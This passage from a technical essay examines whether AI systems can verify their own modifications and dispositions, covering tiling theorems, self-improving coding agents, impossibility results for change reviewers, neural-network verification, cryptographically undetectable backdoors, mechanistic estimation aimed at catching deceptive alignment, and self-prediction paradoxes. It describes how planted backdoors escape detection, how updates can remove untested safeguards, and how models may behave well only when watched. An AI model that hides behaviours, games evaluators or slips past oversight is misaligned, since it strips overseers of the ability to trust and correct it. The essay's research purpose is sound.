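Their remaining theorem covers an agent that reasons about its later decisions. It assumes that a modification can fix only one other decision and can't force further modifications. Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself today so that it will press green tomorrow. If the world is fair, this is worth the same as leaving its code alone and pressing green tomorrow anyway, which is worth no more than taking the best action available tomorrow. The agent knows that it will choose tomorrow's action by the same decision rule, and it expects this rule to do as well as the best action, even though it doesn't know which action that is. So it gains nothing by fixing the choice today.

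Most of the trust comes from the agent's expectation that its later choice will be as good as the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent estimates the value of its future actions as accurately as if it knew them. The agent also needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. Logical induction provides these, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for commitments.

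*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal working notes, examines what happens if the agent's estimate is slightly wrong. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, then no modification looks more than ε better than leaving the code alone. For the agent to trust itself fully, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the decisions that a modification could affect.

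Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorems show only that modification is not strictly better, so an indifferent agent might still remove a safeguard. The fairness assumption may also fail for AI systems whose developers can read their weights. If a developer shuts down systems because of what she finds inside them, the payoff depends on more than outward behaviour. An agent can also trust a successor that shares its mistakes, because trust in this sense concerns what the agent prefers, not whether the successor is reliable.

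### Test scores in place of proofs

Today's self-rewriting systems do not prove that their changes are useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, relies on benchmarks instead. It is a coding agent that rewrites the software around a language model while the model's weights stay the same. It keeps an archive of its versions, selects one, has that version propose a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Working versions join the archive and can be selected for further changes. A bad change does little lasting damage because the system can return to an earlier version, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite itself irreversibly.

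Zhang and colleagues describe two related systems that use test results differently. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates a version's promise from the long-term success of its descendants, because a version that scores well itself may be poor at producing better ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) evolves its evaluators along with its agents, in separate stages so that the standard does not shift constantly.

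Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct any of these systems, because a test score is evidence about a program, not a general claim about proofs. But a score covers only the tasks in the test, so it stays the same if a change removes a safeguard that no test exercises. Progress can also stop early. Zhang and colleagues report that when models criticise and revise their own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback the revisions often make the answers worse.

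### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automated reviewer could accept every real improvement to an agent and reject every other proposed change. They treat agents as programs, and score a program 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A change from program p to program q is an improvement if q has the higher score. The reviewer can be any program that always halts.

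No such reviewer is always right. Let p be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. Let q be a program that runs the reviewer on the change from p to q, then outputs 0 if the reviewer accepts and 1 if it rejects. Like Panigrahy and Sharan's Gödel_program, q does the opposite of what the verdict on it implies, so either verdict is wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan's system could answer "don't know", but this reviewer must accept or reject.

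Moser and colleagues also consider a searcher that reads the code of a program that generates proposals. It only has to return one improvement if the list contains any, rather than judge every proposal. They construct a generator whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all p. When q runs, it runs the searcher on this generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returned q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. Otherwise q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher has missed it.

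Adding randomness to the reviewer does not help. If a reviewer always finishes, whatever its coin tosses, and is wrong at most a third of the time on each proposal, another program can simulate all its possible coin tosses and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a reviewer that is always right, which is impossible. Hiding the reviewer's code does not help either. This makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the reviewer from its past decisions. If a system reviews its own modifications and can read its own weights, the reviewer's code is not hidden from the proposer.

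Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about reviewers is close to Rice's theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. They have formalized their main theorems in Lean. The results concern the worst case, and a proposal as contrived as q may never come up. A reviewer can also avoid one kind of error entirely by tolerating the other. For example, it could accept a change only if it has a proof that the change is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, every accepted change is an improvement, but the reviewer misses infinitely many others. To prove that q improves on p, it has to prove that p does not output 1, and p may fail to do so because it runs forever. A program can list everything that a given system proves, but no program can list all the cases of this kind, so the system cannot prove them all.

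The impossibility disappears if the reviewer looks only at what programs do within a time limit, because it can run p and q for a fixed number of steps and compare the results. A searcher can do the same for a fixed number of proposals. Then q fails because it runs out of time: before it could answer, it would have to run the whole search, including the simulation of itself.

However, a series of changes that each improve the score within the time limit can make a system steadily worse. Moser and colleagues give an example. With ten tasks, the original program can solve all ten, but too slowly to finish within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and give up on another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. No program in the example refers to itself or tries to deceive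 the reviewer.

Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss in this example. They don't determine how fast such a decline can happen if the system adapts to the schedule of these checks. Their theorems don't apply to a reviewer that consults a human, because a human is not a program that always finishes. A human wouldn't necessarily do better, though, since someone who looked only at the measured scores in the example would also have approved all five updates.

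## Why reading the weights does not reveal the dispositions

An AI system that can open its weights file has a complete description of the calculation it performs. To decide whether to accept a change to that file, or whether to rely on itself as it is, the system also needs to know its dispositions, meaning what it would do across the situations it could meet, including ones that never arise. For example, a model may be disposed to give away passwords to anyone who asks in Latin, even if nobody ever does. The weights and the software around them determine these dispositions, but somebody still has to work them out, and the difficulties are much the same for the developer, an outside auditor and the model itself.

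### The text of a program and its behaviour

Consider a program that takes a positive whole number and follows two rules. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add 1. The program repeats this until it reaches 1, then prints "done".

Anyone can read this program in a few seconds and carry out each step. From 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. From 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1, which is hard to guess from the two rules. The question of whether the program prints "done" for every starting number is named after Lothar Collatz, a mathematician who studied such sequences in the 1930s. Computers have confirmed that the program does so for every number up to more than 10²⁰, but nobody has proved it in general.

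The program therefore either has the disposition to always finish or lacks it. Nobody knows which, even though we can read all of its code, which is billions of times shorter than a weights file.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program stops on that input. The proof uses the same trick as Panigrahy and Sharan's Gödel_program. If a program H always gave the right answer, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about D.

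In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. He proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. A property of behaviour is one that depends only on what output a program gives for each input. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, contrasts these with properties of the description, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, which a computer can check.

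Take the property "answers yes to the question 'Is 7 prime?'", and suppose that a program D could always decide it. We could then solve the halting problem:

1. Choose a program G that has the property. A program that never stops on any input lacks it, because it gives no answer.
2. Given any program M and an input for it, write a new program M′. It first runs M on that input and ignores the result. It then runs G on whatever question it received.
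3. If M stops, M′ gives the same answers as G and so has the property. If M runs for ever, M′ never answers anything and so lacks it.
4. D's verdict on M′ therefore settles whether M stops. No program can do this for every M, so D does not exist.

The proof works for any property of behaviour that a program lacks if it never stops. If a program that never stops has the property, we apply the proof to the opposite property, since a program that decides one also decides the other.

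Both theorems rule out a method that works for *every* program, but people can still analyse particular programs. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia published a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel of several thousand lines, behaves as its specification requires. Neither theorem rules out a verifier that answers "don't know" when it cannot decide.

We can also build a system so that we can easily prove how it will behave, as with a model that submits its statements to a proof checker. If a developer adds software that discards any output containing a 16-digit number, the system will never print one, whatever the model's weights are. But this works only if a short program can recognise the outputs we want to avoid.

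Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Rice's theorem and related theorems that nobody can verify the safety of an AI system that is fully general and able to modify itself. I think the theorems don't support a conclusion this strong. They apply to a verifier that must give the right verdict on every system, whereas a developer needs a verdict on one system and can decline to deploy anything she cannot verify. He accepts that verifying one fixed, finite system at one moment is possible in principle.

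### How much a finite network costs to check

Rice's theorem does not apply to a network with a fixed context window, since such a network is equivalent to a finite table. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this helps less than it seems, citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in every finite structure. The proof uses a sentence that describes a machine's run and is true in some finite structure exactly if the machine stops. The theorem matters for a single guarantee meant to cover finite systems of every size. For one network, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

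With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only the network's outputs must in the worst case try every input, since the network could misbehave on any input it skipped. The paper therefore recommends restricting the claim being verified to a set of inputs defined by a rule, such as all prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers, so that a verifier can treat them together.

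A verifier that has the weights can reason about the calculation instead of running it on every input. The standard case is a network whose neurons use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Given the network, a range of allowed inputs and a range of bad outputs, the verifier has to determine whether any allowed input gives a bad output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether a given input is an example. But a method that always solved the problem quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none exists.

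The proof translates an NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. Each clause becomes a ReLU neuron that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, even if several are, and 0 if all three are 0.
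3. The network adds up the results. The total equals the number of clauses exactly if every clause is true.
4. A network's inputs can also be fractions, which have to be ruled out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, it is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

An input that gives the full total in step 3 and zeros in step 4 exists exactly if the formula has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

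The question is hard because ReLUs switch on and off. Once we fix which ones are on, the network is a linear function, and the question reduces to linear programming, which computers do fast, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out large groups of patterns at once, but sometimes too many remain to check.

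Safety claims are usually claims that *no* allowed input gives a bad output. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that checking several types of such claims is co-NP-complete. One bad input is enough to refute a false claim, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of a true one.

### What verification tools can handle

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks can be easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools that competed on more than 3,600 cases, each with a time limit. A tool settles a case by proving a claim about the network or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on each neuron's output over the whole range of inputs, and divides the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose.

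| Networks | Parameters in each | Claim | Cases the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing some of a picture's pixels slightly does not change its label | 18 of 18 |
| Two mid-sized image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | The turning advice is acceptable over a range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
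| Two sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |

VGG16 is large, but each of its 18 cases concerns small variations on a single picture. Transformers are much harder to verify. A language model with a trillion weights is more than ten million times the size of the transformers in the competition.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. I would not put much weight on this, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can hardly show whether a tool accepts false claims. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

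For very small networks, the tools can establish a disposition across every possible situation. One benchmark has twelve networks, each with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, meant to certify that a control system stays safe. The claim covers every state the system could be in, and the winning tool proved it for six networks and refuted it for the other six.

The proofs may also not hold for the network as it runs, because many tools treat the calculation as exact, whereas the software rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to a boundary can therefore count as a counterexample on one implementation and not on another.

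A system examining its own weights would need tools like these, and it might be able to write them. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But running a verifier would still take time and computing power, even if the system wrote it itself.

### Behaviour that somebody has hidden

The argument so far has assumed that nobody tried to make the network hard to read. A login program shows how someone could. It stores a hash of the password instead of the password, so anyone who reads the program can see that a special input exists but can't work out what it is.

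In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a person who trains a network can hide even the existence of the special inputs. One of their two kinds of construction can be added to any classifier. If digital signatures are secure, no efficient observer who can only run the network can find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. A person who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks the signature.

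The other construction works even against someone who can read the weights. It applies to a training method that keeps the first layer's weights random and adjusts only the next layer. The trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the next layer as usual. Anyone who knows the secret can flip the network's answer by changing an input slightly. Without the secret, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from one without the pattern, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some modern encryption relies on similar assumptions.

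The theorem about readers of weights covers only simple networks of this type and, under a different assumption, some small ReLU networks. The method in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) works on a network trained in any way, provided that the trainer then obfuscates it. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but reveals as little as possible about how it works. Under cryptographic assumptions, even someone with all the weights cannot tell whether the obfuscated network contains a planted behaviour. The paper also extends the method to language models. However, ordinary training does not include obfuscation, and both results concern a trainer who hides something on purpose, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces behaviour hidden this well.

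*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that similarly blocks testing, since no efficient method can find an input that triggers the planted behaviour. All of these results would apply to a network that examined itself, because a model that reads its own weights with ordinary tools is an efficient algorithm without the trainer's secret.

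### Estimating behaviour without running the network

Often we don't need a proof, only an estimate of how frequently a network does something. The usual method is to run it on many random inputs and count. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and a million runs will probably miss something that happens once in a billion.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to get such estimates by analysing the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports its first clear success. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple function such as ReLU. ARC's method starts with statistics of the input distribution, such as averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes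 them. For wide MLPs with random weights, this estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation.

The Alignment Research Center is interested in rare and deliberate misbehaviour. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that good mechanistic estimates for the most capable models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training. A deceptively aligned model behaves well because it expects to benefit from appearing safe, so watching its behaviour may not expose it.

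The result covers only untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compares it to the base case of a proof by induction and describes the next step, trained networks, as much harder. This seems right, since the useful parts of a trained network are those that differ from random weights.

ARC calls the belief behind this work the matching sampling principle, a name it explains in *Competing with sampling*. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, an algorithm that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. The 2026 paper calls this conjecture bold. If it is true, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

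The conjecture also assumes that the estimator receives the training history, or whatever process selected the weights, along with the weights. So even if ARC is right, the weights alone may not be enough. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, for example, the weights look honestly trained, and the evidence of tampering is in how the trainer drew the random numbers.

According to jamesrahenry's blog post *predicting a network without running*, ARC has offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimates from weights, which suggests that ARC does not consider the problem nearly solved.

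### Language models that read weights

Other researchers have tried giving the weights to a language model and asking it questions. Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, to read the weights of transformers with only about 2,000 parameters. Its first task was to predict a transformer's output. When it had to simulate one block of the transformer in a single pass, it was right 45 per cent of the time, which it could have achieved by ignoring that block's weights. When the researchers split the calculation into five passes and let ordinary code do the steps in between, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

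They then trained a reader to answer questions about harmless oddities in the weights, such as whether any neurons never activate, and tested whether it could detect planted behaviours that were absent from its training. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen tampered network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The reader scored 0.93 on the standard type of planted behaviour and 0.81 on a mixture of four types, some of which the team designed to escape detection. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of the tampered networks, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones.

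It did worse, at 0.73, when the team started its training from the reader that had learned to simulate networks. Learning to calculate a network's output for a given input apparently helped little with recognising what sort of network it was. Kabra and colleagues say that their reader detects statistical traces of a planted behaviour, not the mechanism itself, and that feeding in all the weights becomes too computationally demanding beyond a few million parameters.

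An easier task is to describe how further training changed a model's weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe such changes in themselves, and *Imprint Reader* (2026) extends this to factual and behavioural changes in previously unseen weight updates. Even an accurate description of the change leaves out whatever was already in the model.

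*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examines another team's much stronger claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read and write weights directly. That team reported that the model named the game a small network had learned to play, repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5 per cent of its weights, and wrote game-playing networks from scratch.

The paper tested the reading part on small image classifiers trained on five different datasets. The model recovered real structure from the weights, but it also filled gaps with familiar material. In one case it described a geometric frog where the network had learned a patch of forest in satellite images. Some of its success may not have come from the weights. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even without its weights.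 An AI system describing its own weights might likewise be repeating what it had read about similar models.

### What interpretability can read by late 2026

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Most of its methods examine activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, rather than the weights alone. Somebody therefore has to choose the inputs, and a disposition that none of them brings out can remain undetected.

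The sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool, is a second network that breaks each set of activations down into a small number of features, ideally ones that people can name, such as "Spanish text". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. It also covers problems with the method, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed. Because of this last problem, two equally careful lists of what is "in" a model may differ.

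Researchers have also traced circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task such as adding numbers. But Barez and colleagues describe a growing "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They say it is unclear whether present methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Labelling features by hand is slow, so researchers now delegate it to AI agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes a label for a feature of Google's Gemma-2 models, writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve that should not, runs them, and revises the label. One feature that had seemed to be about technology and troubleshooting turned out to respond to informal French. The system never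 settled on a single label for another feature, because code and scientific prose both fitted.

They report that a revised label beat the original for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on which model wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the system made up to four revisions and any of them could beat the original. If all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would score highest about 80 per cent of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that revision can help, since the agents found something specific that the first label had missed.

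Interpretability tools can find a feature for explosives and show that it affects whether the model refuses a request. But to infer the model's dispositions from a list of features, we would need to know how thousands of features combine on inputs that nobody has tried.

### "Honest" is not written in the parameters

If all of this worked perfectly, we would have a table of the probability of every output for every prompt. The table would contain everything that the weights determine about the model's text, but we would still have to decide which entries count as honest.

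Reading the weights does not reveal a system's dispositions, partly because the weights do not fully specify what the outputs mean. For example, an image classifier might output ten numbers, and a convention outside the weights file specifies that the seventh stands for frogs. The same weights with another list of labels would be a different classifier. Language models have less of this problem because their outputs are words, but the words still refer to things outside the file. "The museum is open today" is true on some days and false on others, even though the weights stay the same.

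We usually call someone honest if they say what they believe and don't try to mislead. To check this in a model, we would have to decide what counts as its belief and then find it in the activations. If a company's standing instructions contain a false price and the model repeats it, the model has said something false but may not have been dishonest. Two auditors with identical data could disagree about whether it was dishonest, and more computing power would not settle the disagreement.

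Verification tools avoid the problem by checking a claim that someone has already turned into numbers. The competition's sentence benchmark was meant to show that a classifier treats sentences with the same meaning alike. Its designers generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The tools then checked every point in the box. The box stands in for "same meaning", but some points in it may correspond to no sentence, and some paraphrases may lie outside it. The proof did not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

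Rice's theorem and the results on self-improvement also assume that somebody has specified the property. Moser and colleagues assume there is a score for how good a program is, and accept that this score may be uncomputable.

### Developers still test

People who have every weight of a model still learn its dispositions mainly by running it. Barez and colleagues list red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour, among the standard safety measures, and warn that it can miss deceptive models. Even people who edit weights directly rely on tests to learn what the edits did. In 2026 the team that had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, reported changing 0.016 per cent of them. The team knew exactly which weights had changed, but its evidence for the effect was the model's score on 500 mathematics problems, which rose from 7.9 to 48.1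 per cent. That score does not show whether the edit also changed how the model responds to, say, medical questions.

Testing can give strong evidence about common behaviour. If a model passes three million independent tests, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million. But a service that handles a hundred million prompts a day could still fail up to a hundred times daily.

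This calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble users' prompts and that the model responds to both in the same way. A developer who tests only in English will not discover that the model gives away passwords in Latin, however many tests she runs. A model that tests a copy of itself will also miss this unless its tests include Latin prompts.

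## Predicting one's own next output

When a model tests a copy of itself on Latin prompts, the model's expectations don't affect the copy's answers. But when a system predicts the answer it is about to give, the prediction can affect that answer. Some of the resulting difficulties would remain even if the system could work out everything that follows from its weights.

### A model told to contradict itself

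A developer gives a model tools for reading its weights and this instruction: "Analyse your weights and work out whether you will answer A or B. Announce your prediction, then give the other answer." Assume that the model follows instructions perfectly. If it announces A, it answers B, and vice versa, so its prediction is false however well it analyses its weights. As with Panigrahy and Sharan's Gödel_program, the model can avoid making a false statement only by making no statement.

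An outside observer can predict the answer by running the same weights on the same prompt with the same random seed. The output might be "I predict A. My answer is B." The observer then predicts B, which is correct as long as that prediction is kept out of the model's input. The observer could be another instance of the same model.

If the model habitually announces A when it can't decide, it can work out that it will announce A and then answer B. But it can't use this knowledge to make its announcement correct.

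### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers have discussed cases like this since the 1960s, usually about people or physical devices. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, and could therefore calculate the whole future. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build and is consistent with deterministic laws. But if Laplace's intelligence has to feed its prediction to the box, the prediction will be wrong.

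Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a case in which the predictor keeps the prediction secret. The person being predicted has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction, and does something else. Scriven concluded that even a secret prediction cannot succeed, that the same holds for suitably programmed computers, and that determinism therefore does not imply predictability. He compared this to Gödel's theorem. Learning more about the person makes new predictions possible, but the person can learn the same things and defeat those predictions too.

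David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the person being predicted cannot both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, which includes the person's calculation of what the predictor will predict. If the person stops after a fixed number of steps, a predictor with more time can work out the result. This reply seems right. Access to the weights can give a model and its auditor the same information, but it doesn't determine which of them can calculate for longer.

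Ismael's own answer to the paradox has two parts. First, nobody inside the universe can have the information Laplace required. The laws determine a future event only together with everything that could affect it, and since nothing travels faster than light, some of those influences cannot yet have reached the predictor. Second, the prediction is itself one of the causes of what the box does. To predict the event correctly, the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction, then revise it accordingly, and so on.

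The contrarian model's failure must come from the effect of its announcement on its answer. Missing information is a poor explanation, because everything that determines the answer, apart from hardware faults, fits into files that the model could read.

*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable, and so does not support the view that free will is compatible with determinism. The paper is right about outside observers, who can predict the contrarian model. It is also hard to see how the paradox could establish anything about freedom when a two-line program can produce it. But Ismael's point about predictors whose predictions affect the outcome still holds.

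### The one correct forecast

A system could forecast its answer as a probability p of answering A, rather than as a single letter. Suppose it then answers A with probability 1 − p, so that a forecast of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.1. The forecast is correct only if p = 1 − p, which means p = 0.5.

Scriven thought a contrary person could falsify a forecast of how often she will make a choice as easily as other forecasts. If the predictor says she will choose a certain way r per cent of the time, she can choose that way (100 − r) per cent of the time instead. He overlooked the case where r is 50, in which this strategy fulfills the forecast.

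Suppose a system announces a probability p that it will answer A, and f(p) is the probability that it then does so. The forecast is correct exactly when f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the graph of f must meet the line y = p. The economist Herbert Simon used a similar argument to show that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if the forecast changes how people vote.

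Scriven objected to Simon that voters' reactions may jump at 50 per cent, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate receives 52 per cent of the vote whenever the forecast gives her 50 per cent or less, and 48 per cent whenever it gives her more. Every forecast is then wrong. A system can likewise make every forecast of its own answer wrong by answering A whenever it has announced a probability below 0.5 of answering A, and B otherwise.

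A language model announces its forecast as text, so f(p), the probability of A after the model announces p, is defined only for forecasts it can write. With two decimal places there are 101 of these, and perhaps none is exactly right. But if f changes by at most 0.03 between neighboring forecasts, some forecast is within 0.02 of the resulting probability of A. This is because, as p goes from 0 to 1, f(p) − p starts at zero or above, ends at zero or below, and falls by at most 0.04 at each step.

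In some cases, any forecast a system makes about its own output will be correct. Ismael imagines asking a device, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever it displays is right. Similarly, a model that announces a letter and then outputs that letter always predicts itself correctly, but this is not evidence that it knows anything about its weights.

To find a fixed point, the system needs to know f. For the rule "answer A with probability 1 − p", it can get f from the instruction. Otherwise, it can run copies of itself with different announcements and record the answers, which requires running its weights but not reading them.

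### Reflective oracles

A system may need to predict many programs that consult its predictions, and these programs may also affect one another. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved that, in theory, there are consistent predictions for all such programs at once. Their proof uses a reflective oracle, the imaginary device from the procrastination paradox. When asked whether program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

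Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5. M outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. By Kleene's recursion theorem, M can obtain its own code, which it needs for the query. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then x would be 1 and M would never output 1, a contradiction.
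2. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then x would be 0 and M would always output 1, another contradiction.
3. So 1 − x is exactly 0.5, and the oracle answers as if by tossing a fair coin.

A system's output can change abruptly with the oracle's answer, but because the oracle can answer at random, the probability of each output varies smoothly with the oracle's chance of answering yes. The system can find its own probability of giving a particular output to any desired precision by asking whether it is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75, and continuing to halve the range. It can never confirm the exact value this way, because the oracle's answer looks the same whether or not the probability equals the number asked about.

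No computer can implement a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can keep revising its estimates of an oracle's behaviour so that they approach the correct values, but nobody can tell how close they are at a given moment. Having its own code lets a system state a question about itself for the oracle, but does not give it the oracle.

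Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. If both players are programs that have each other's code, each could try to run the other to predict its choice, but then neither would ever finish. With a reflective oracle, each player can choose its best action, and both choose heads half the time.

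### A simulation that contains itself

A cooperative model can run into a similar loop if it tries to predict its next output by running its own program on the current input. The program begins by running a copy of itself on that input, and the copy begins the same way, so no answer ever appears.

We can also show by counting steps that a system cannot simulate its entire run and then report the result within that same run. Suppose the run takes N steps. Simulating all of them would take at least N steps, and printing the result would take more, so the run would take more than N steps, which is a contradiction. The argument applies only to full, step-by-step simulation, since a program that always answers A can predict its output without simulating itself.

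The introspective programs of Zhang and colleagues avoid an endless loop by simulating themselves for a limited number of steps, so the simulation never reaches the end of their own run. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, a run of a million steps can simulate at most its first 100,000 steps. Within those steps, the simulated copy can simulate at most its own first 10,000.

Weight access doesn't change this argument. An agent that loads its own weights with a Python tool gets into the same loop as one that calls itself over a network. Either can avoid the loop by running the copy on the question alone, without the instruction to predict, but the copy is then answering a different prompt.

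### Putting the prediction into the context

A network with a fixed context window is equivalent to a lookup table with one row for each possible input. The question "Which title is better, A or B?" has one row, and the same question followed by "You will choose A" has another. The weights determine both rows, but the outputs may differ, so a correct prediction for the first input may be wrong for the second.

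In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that even an observer who knew everything about your brain could not give you an infallible prediction of whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. Reading the prediction changes the brain state on which the observer based it. If he tries to allow for this change, he must also allow for the effects of allowing for it, without end. If the brain is deterministic, an observer who kept the prediction to himself could still forecast the choice. MacKay thought this limit separated voluntary actions from involuntary ones such as sneezes, which an observer can predict correctly even if he tells you. He called it the logical indeterminacy of a free choice.

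The regress is avoidable. The observer only needs to know what you would choose after reading "porridge" and what you would choose after reading "prunes":

| Choice after reading "porridge" | Choice after reading "prunes" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Porridge | Prunes | Both |
| Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

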